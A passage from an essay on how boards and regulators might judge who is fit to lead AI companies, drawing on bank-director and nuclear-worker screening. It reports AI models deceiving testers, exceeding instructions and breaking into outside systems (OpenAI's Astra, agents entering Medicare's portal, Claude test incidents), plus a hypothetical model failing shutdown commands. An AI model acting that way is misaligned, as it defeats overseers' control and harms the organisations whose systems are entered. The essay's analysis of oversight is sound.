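A later independent review by Sir Christopher Kelly traced much of the shortfall to a 2009 merger with a building society, before Flowers became chair, and to poor management of capital and risk. The Treasury Committee (2014) examined why Project Verde had failed. Its chairman, Andrew Tyrie, said Flowers had "lacked any of the requisite financial services experience", according to The Grocer.

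*FCA bans former Co-operative Bank chair Paul Flowers* reports that the regulator banned Flowers from the industry in 2018 after finding that his conduct showed a lack of fitness and propriety. The decision was about his behaviour, including his use of a work phone and email account, not his understanding of banking. A better interview might have revealed how little he knew about banking, but probably not this behaviour.

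### Workers at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants check a much larger group of people, because a single worker with a grievance or a drinking problem could cause an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the rules. The details below describe the rules as they stood in 2025, and some may have changed because an executive order that May required the commission to rewrite its regulations.

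Anyone who wants to enter a nuclear plant's protected areas without an escort needs authorization. The plant's operator checks the person's identity, past jobs, credit history and references, and sends fingerprints to the FBI for a criminal record check. The applicant also takes a standardized psychological test. If the results raise concerns, or if the job is among the most sensitive, a psychologist or psychiatrist interviews the applicant. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years.

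Separate fitness-for-duty rules cover whether someone who has passed these checks is fit to work on a particular day. Operators test workers for drugs and alcohol before granting access, after certain accidents, when someone behaves suspiciously, and at random. The number of random tests each year must equal at least half the number of workers covered. People in key jobs may not normally work more than 16 hours in any 24, or 72 hours in a week, because exhaustion, like alcohol, can impair judgment.

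Between tests, plants rely on behavioural observation. They train everyone with access to notice signs of drug use, fatigue or hostile intent in colleagues, generally by looking for changes from a person's normal behaviour. Everyone with access must report concerns.

Unlike an interview panel, colleagues can compare a person's demeanor with how they behaved last month. If a talkative control room operator becomes quiet and starts arriving late, that is a reason to ask what is wrong, even though an interviewer who met him that day might find him impressively calm. A colleague's report leads to a conversation, a drug test or a medical examination, which can show that nothing is wrong.

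Observation by colleagues has weaknesses too. They don't know how a contractor who arrived last week normally behaves, and a man who has drunk heavily for years may seem the same every day. Workers may also hesitate to report a friend who could lose his job.

### Do these checks prevent harm?

Nobody appears to have run an experiment in which some banks or nuclear plants screened people and others did not, and such an experiment would be hard to justify. Indirect evidence supports some of the individual checks.

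Past misconduct helps predict future misconduct. In 2019, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported that about 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. But many who lost their jobs soon found new ones in the industry, so these records protect customers only if employers act on them.

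The evidence on directors' expertise is contradictory. In 2009, Harald Hau and Marcel Thum found that German banks whose supervisory boards had less financial experience suffered larger losses in the financial crisis. But Bernadette Minton and colleagues later found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. Directors who understand complicated investments may be better at spotting bad ones, but they may also be more willing to let the bank buy them.

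Alcohol testing probably prevents some harm. In 2009, Joanne Brady and colleagues found that American truck and bus drivers involved in fatal crashes were 23 percent less likely to have been drinking after testing became mandatory. Their study was observational, and nuclear plants have too few serious accidents for a similar one. Plants report how many workers fail their tests, but those figures don't show how many accidents testing prevents.

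Psychological tests are least likely to prove useful against sabotage, because saboteurs are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one worker in 100,000 would sabotage a plant, and that a test would catch 90 percent of such people but wrongly flag 5 percent of everyone else. Only about one in 5,600 of the people it flagged would be a saboteur. Screening also doesn't stop every insider. In August 2014, somebody drained the lubricating oil from a turbine at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium, causing very expensive damage. Investigators suspected someone who worked there but never identified the culprit.

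These checks also don't address bad decisions that sober, trustworthy-seeming people make together. In autumn 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that workers could inspect its reactor for cracks. The company argued for more time and got until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The company later agreed to pay $28 million over false statements its employees had made to the Commission about earlier inspections.

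## How should oversight bodies judge who is fit to govern powerful AI?

Bank supervisors can reject a director, and a nuclear plant can reject a control room operator. No public body appears to have the same power over the people who run AI companies. Several public bodies can examine a company or its models, but only the company's board, or whoever chooses the board, can remove a chief executive for poor judgment.

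### Who can judge an AI leader now?

| Body | Main powers | What it can assess |
|---|---|---|
| A company's board | Hires and dismisses the chief executive | People, the company and its models |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees safety practices and can stop a release | Models and practices, and people only through its members' votes on the wider board |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects directors | Directors, and executives only through them |
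| Auditors under the White House accord | Will review safety controls | The company |
| The EU's AI Office | Demands documents and evaluates models | Companies and models |
| Regulators proposed in Congress | Would test models and block dangerous ones | Companies and models |

OpenAI's committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 on the condition that the committee have the power to stop a release. Anthropic set up its trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors.

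Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the auditors will report to the companies' own boards and that no public authority will receive their findings. An auditor who found that a chief executive had ignored a failed test might therefore have to report this to directors whom that executive had helped choose.

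Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models through its AI Office, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU law requires a fitness test for bank directors but not for AI executives.

The US Commerce Department also examines models rather than people. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress for a regulator within the same department, one of which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the proposals has become law.

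Boards can act on their judgment of a leader, but they often depend on that leader for information. Public bodies are more independent but lack the power to act. Boards could improve how they assess leaders without a new law, and a legislature could give a regulator the power to reject a chief executive.

### Promises that cost something to keep

Any executive can promise to put safety first. The promise becomes better evidence once the executive has lost money, time or a contract by keeping it, because a careless executive would have been more likely to break it. An assessor who asks a candidate for examples will hear about the promises they kept. She can instead list the safety promises the candidate has made, with dates, before she finds out what happened to them. She can then check whether each one came due, what the candidate stood to lose by keeping it, and what the candidate did.

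OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what testers asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI was holding back an expected major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

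OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is good evidence that its safety tests can stop a release, which successful launches could not have shown. It is weaker evidence about the judgment of OpenAI's leaders. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about sales might have shelved it too. OpenAI was also under heavy criticism at the time because its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. And it turned out to lose little by shelving the model, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

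Outsiders also know little about how OpenAI decided. The company confirmed the news only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, and outsiders can't tell how many earlier models got similar results and went on sale anyway. According to Görgen, who cites The New York Times, the employees who had warned OpenAI about poor monitoring were told that tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Shelving Astra may mean the company has changed, or it may be an exception.

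An assessor with access to OpenAI's records would want to see the pass mark the company set before the tests, the test results, and the minutes of the meeting about the release. If an executive had argued for release and lost, the safety team, not the executive, would deserve credit for the decision.

### Forecasts written down in advance

A board can collect forecasts with little effort. Before any discussion, its secretary can ask each executive separately for probabilities on questions that will have clear answers within months, such as whether the next model will pass a particular safety test at the first attempt, or whether the safety team will get its promised computing power by March. The secretary stores the answers and later calculates each person's Brier score.

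The wording of forecasting questions matters a great deal, because nobody can fairly score a forecast if a company and its reviewer can disagree about whether the event has happened. For example, METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' safety claims. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

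Forecasts made in words rather than numbers cause a similar problem. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, meaning harmful aims nobody has noticed. One director might read that as a 10 percent chance and another as 1 percent.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano (2026), a safety researcher who joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September 2026, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. He added that these figures express his beliefs and don't come from a precise model. Colleagues can argue with a number more easily than with "very unlikely", but scoring the one-year estimate would teach them almost nothing. If the year passes safely, Christiano's squared-error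 penalty will be 0.04², or 0.0016, only slightly worse than the perfect score of 0 for someone who saw no risk at all.

### Bad news and the people who bring it

To judge whether an executive welcomes bad news, an assessor can pick ten old warnings at random from the company's records and find out when the executive heard each one, what changed, and whether the person who raised it still has a job. She should also ask former employees about warnings that never got into the records. Asking executives whether they welcome bad news is pointless, because they all say yes.

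Two incidents from 2026 show the kind of evidence she might find. In July, Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 test transcripts had identified three security tests in which its Claude models gained access to outside systems. In August, staff collecting transcripts to share with METR found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the mistake and a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. OpenAI did worse after one of its agents broke into the portal of Medicare, the Australian health system. Görgen reports that the company learned of the break-in in August, told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox, and left the case off a list of incidents it published days later.

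Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing an account of its failed search. But it found the gap because it was preparing records for an outsider, which supports outside checks even on companies that seem candid. Neither incident is direct evidence about a particular executive until someone establishes when that executive learned of it.

An assessor can also check whether a leader lets critics examine the company's work. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's verdict on Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed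 the review or deleted parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

Allowing a critical review is better evidence of good stewardship than claiming to welcome criticism. But Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

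Anthropic has since given METR more access. It announced in October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential information, however. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because that evidence might help other developers advance faster. Readers can see METR's conclusions, but they have to trust METR that the evidence supports them.

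Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, since METR can't stop a release. But the October review suggests that these ties have not kept METR from criticising Anthropic in public, although nobody can know what a reviewer without such ties would have added.

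### Different audiences and private interests

An assessor can test a leader's consistency by choosing one question, such as whether the company's next model could cause a catastrophe, and comparing what the leader told investors, regulators, staff and journalists about it in the same few months. Görgen notes that Anthropic gave about 80 of the 261 pages of its share prospectus to risk factors, including catastrophic and existential risks. That matches what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in public, but the match is only weak evidence of sincerity because a company that sells shares has legal reasons to list every risk it can identify. Budgets and internal messages would be stronger evidence.

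An assessor can also compare a leader's words with the company's plans. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh points out that Amodei has called for AI companies to slow the advance of their most powerful models, but that the limits he proposes depend on the whole industry. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, so this is not necessarily hypocrisy. The assessor could ask Amodei which steps Anthropic would take if its competitors refused to slow down, write down the answer, and check it a year later.

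To assess conflicts of interest, a reviewer needs a signed declaration from the executive that covers indirect holdings, loans, relatives and side businesses. She can check it against company registers, and use meeting minutes to see whether the executive left the room when a conflict arose. Almost every leader of an AI company gains from releasing models. A declaration can't remove that conflict, but a board can use it to identify which decisions need somebody else's approval.

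### A procedure for choosing a leader

Nobody has tested a fitness assessment on the leaders of AI companies. A board that wants one has to adapt methods that have worked in ordinary jobs, above all the structured interview.

The panel should write down its criteria, what evidence would earn each score, and the lowest score it will accept on each before it meets any candidates. Otherwise its members can decide whom they like and then give the most weight to that person's strengths. Composure should not be one of the criteria. If the post includes taking command in an emergency, the panel can run an unannounced drill and score what the candidate does.

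Every candidate then gets the same questions, follow-up questions and practical task. The oversight body should ask what result would make the candidate stop a launch, because a person can talk about safety at length without committing to anything.

Someone removes the names of people and companies from the transcripts. Two scorers who have not seen or heard the candidates then mark the transcripts separately and compare marks. Scoring from transcripts should lose little, since watching a speaker hardly helps people detect lies, and it is fairer to autistic candidates. Removing names works less well for famous executives, whom the scorers may recognise from their stories. Scorers can also still notice fluency in a transcript, so the practical task should have some answers that are plainly right or wrong.

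The panel should choose the referees itself and include people who left after a disagreement with the candidate. The company has to release them in writing from any promise not to criticize it. Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but Umoh warns that the longer someone has worked on something they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell whether they are acting on principle or trying to excuse themselves. The panel can keep referees' names confidential as long as it tells the candidate the substance of any serious allegation and listens to the reply. It should also ask each referee how they know what they report, because five people may be repeating one rumor.

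After the appointment, the panel should repeat the review every year, and sooner if there is a serious incident or the leader's financial interests change. If its opinion changes, it should record why. METR (2026) did this for an earlier Anthropic risk report by publishing both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differed.

### Pryce and Barlow

In a hypothetical search for an AI company's chief executive, the two finalists are Pryce, who is calm, and Barlow, who flushes, interrupts herself and gets heated. The directors have dinner with each of them and prefer Pryce.

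The panel gives both finalists an hour to review safety test results for a new model due for release in a week. The model failed to shut down on command in 3 of 200 trials. In his transcript, Pryce lists four sensible options and promises to watch the situation closely, but when the panel asks what would make him delay the release, he names no result. Barlow asks whether the three failures happened under the same conditions. She calculates that the same rate would produce 15,000 failures in a million shutdown commands, and says she would hold the release until engineers could explain the three failures.

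Each finalist had also made 20 forecasts in a previous job. Pryce said 90 percent every time and was right 15 times, for a Brier score of 0.21. Barlow gave 12 events an 80 percent chance, and 10 happened. She gave the other eight a 30 percent chance, and two happened, for a better score of 0.16. But if one more of Pryce's forecasts had come true, his score would have been 0.17, so the panel gives them the same mark.

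The panel had decided to score each criterion from 0 to 4 and to reject anyone with less than 2 on any of them.

| Criterion | Pryce | Barlow | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical task | 2 | 4 | Transcripts, scored by people who had seen neither finalist |
| Costly promises | 1 | 3 | Pryce twice promised an outside review before a launch, and twice launched without one. Barlow kept a promise to pause a product and lost a large customer. |
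| Forecasts | 2 | 2 | Brier scores too close to separate them |
| Bad news | 4 | 2 | Pryce answered all ten sampled warnings within a week. Barlow shouted at an engineer who reported a fault, then had it fixed the same day and later promoted him. |
| Consistency | 3 | 3 | No serious contradictions in either record |
| Conflicts of interest | 3 | 2 | Barlow owns shares in a chip supplier, which she declared |
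| Total | 15 | 16 | |

A one-point lead is meaningless, since another pair of scorers could easily have reversed it. Pryce is ruled out because skipping the two reviews he promised put him below the minimum score. He seems to have stayed calm while skipping them. The board offers Barlow the job on the condition that engineers may report faults directly to a director, she sells her shares in the supplier, and the panel reviews her after six months.

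The panel marked Barlow down for her temper because people may stop reporting faults to someone who shouts. It learned about her temper from an engineer's account, not from her red face at the interview. If that engineer had lost his job, she too would have fallen below the minimum, and the board should then have looked for a third candidate.

This example can't show that the procedure chooses better leaders. A board could test that by comparing its scores with what its leaders later did, but it appoints so few leaders that the comparison would take decades unless several companies pooled their records.

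### Should safety depend on character at all?

Some people think it is a mistake to judge who is fit to govern AI, because a dangerous technology should be safe whoever is in charge of it. Christiano wrote that the rest of the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A stricter version of his view would ignore character and rely on rules, inspections and limits on power. Hume similarly advised people who design constitutions to assume that every man is a knave who pursues only his private interest.

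If a board has to choose between a better leader and a rule, such as one that no model is released until an independent team has approved it, it should usually choose the rule. Observers are bad at reading strangers, and a good leader can resign or change. Competition also pushes good and bad leaders in the same direction. An approval rule protects the public when a chief executive is careless, and also when a conscientious one is tired.

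But judging by results requires results that outsiders can verify. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Until then, someone has to interpret ambiguous evidence and decide whether to go ahead, so it matters who that is. For the worst outcomes, results would also come too late to be useful.

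Rules and institutions also depend on people who can weaken or dissolve them. Three of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 lost their seats within days. Anthropic said that year that a large enough majority of its shareholders could change its trust without the trustees' consent. METR has access only as long as Anthropic allows it. Without breaking any rule, a chief executive can also give a safety team too little computing power or lobby against a law that would have protected it.

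Christiano seems to consider character too. In the same statement he said he was encouraged that the committee's other members, the board and OpenAI's leadership take these dangers seriously. The two approaches can be combined if each is used where it has the best evidence. Outsiders see little of a leader and should rely on conduct they can verify. Directors see much more, and they can connect character with institutions by asking an executive when a check last stopped them from doing something they wanted to do, and what happened to that check afterwards. Accepting the decision shows some respect for limits, while replacing the people responsible gives the board a reason to worry, even if the company's rules look excellent on paper.

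### How a fitness test could do harm

Governments could use a fitness test against people who refuse to obey them. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, President Trump could have threatened to declare the company's chief executive unfit if he had had that power. Large companies could also capture the test, for instance by persuading officials to require years of experience that only their staff have. These companies already have more influence than their smaller rivals. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they met officials at the White House in August 2026 and agreed on a voluntary framework for the most advanced models, and that the government kept the framework private.

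These dangers are a reason to spread the power to appoint the panel among several people, publish the reasons for each refusal, let candidates appeal to a court, and have the legislature write narrow criteria. They are also a reason to let boards try such assessments before any government does.

Discrimination would be hard to detect. Blind scoring helps with the interview, but referees may still describe the same firmness as strength in a man and temper in a woman. A panel could compare pass rates across groups, but it would assess too few people to learn much. Suppose it passes eight of ten men and five of ten women. If it treated everyone alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 35 percent of the time. Reviewers would have to read individual decisions and check whether the panel judged similar conduct the same way for everyone.

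Candidates would also learn to game the test. They could make a few promises they could easily keep, forecast only things they were sure of, and take bad news graciously when someone was writing it down. The panel can make this harder by setting the forecasting questions itself and sampling warnings from years before the candidate knew about the assessment. Some gaming would do no harm, because engineers would still get prompt answers to their warnings even if executives gave them only to impress a future panel.

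The greatest danger of testing candidates may be false assurance. Suppose that 10 percent of candidates are unfit, and that a test rejects 70 percent of those but also 20 percent of the fit ones. Of every 1,000 candidates, 750 would pass and 30 of them would be unfit, so the test would cut the share of unfit leaders from 10 percent to 4 percent. But if directors trusted the result and relaxed their other checks, so that twice as many of each leader's dangerous mistakes got through, most of that benefit would disappear. The additional mistakes by the 720 fit leaders could then leave the public worse off than having no test.
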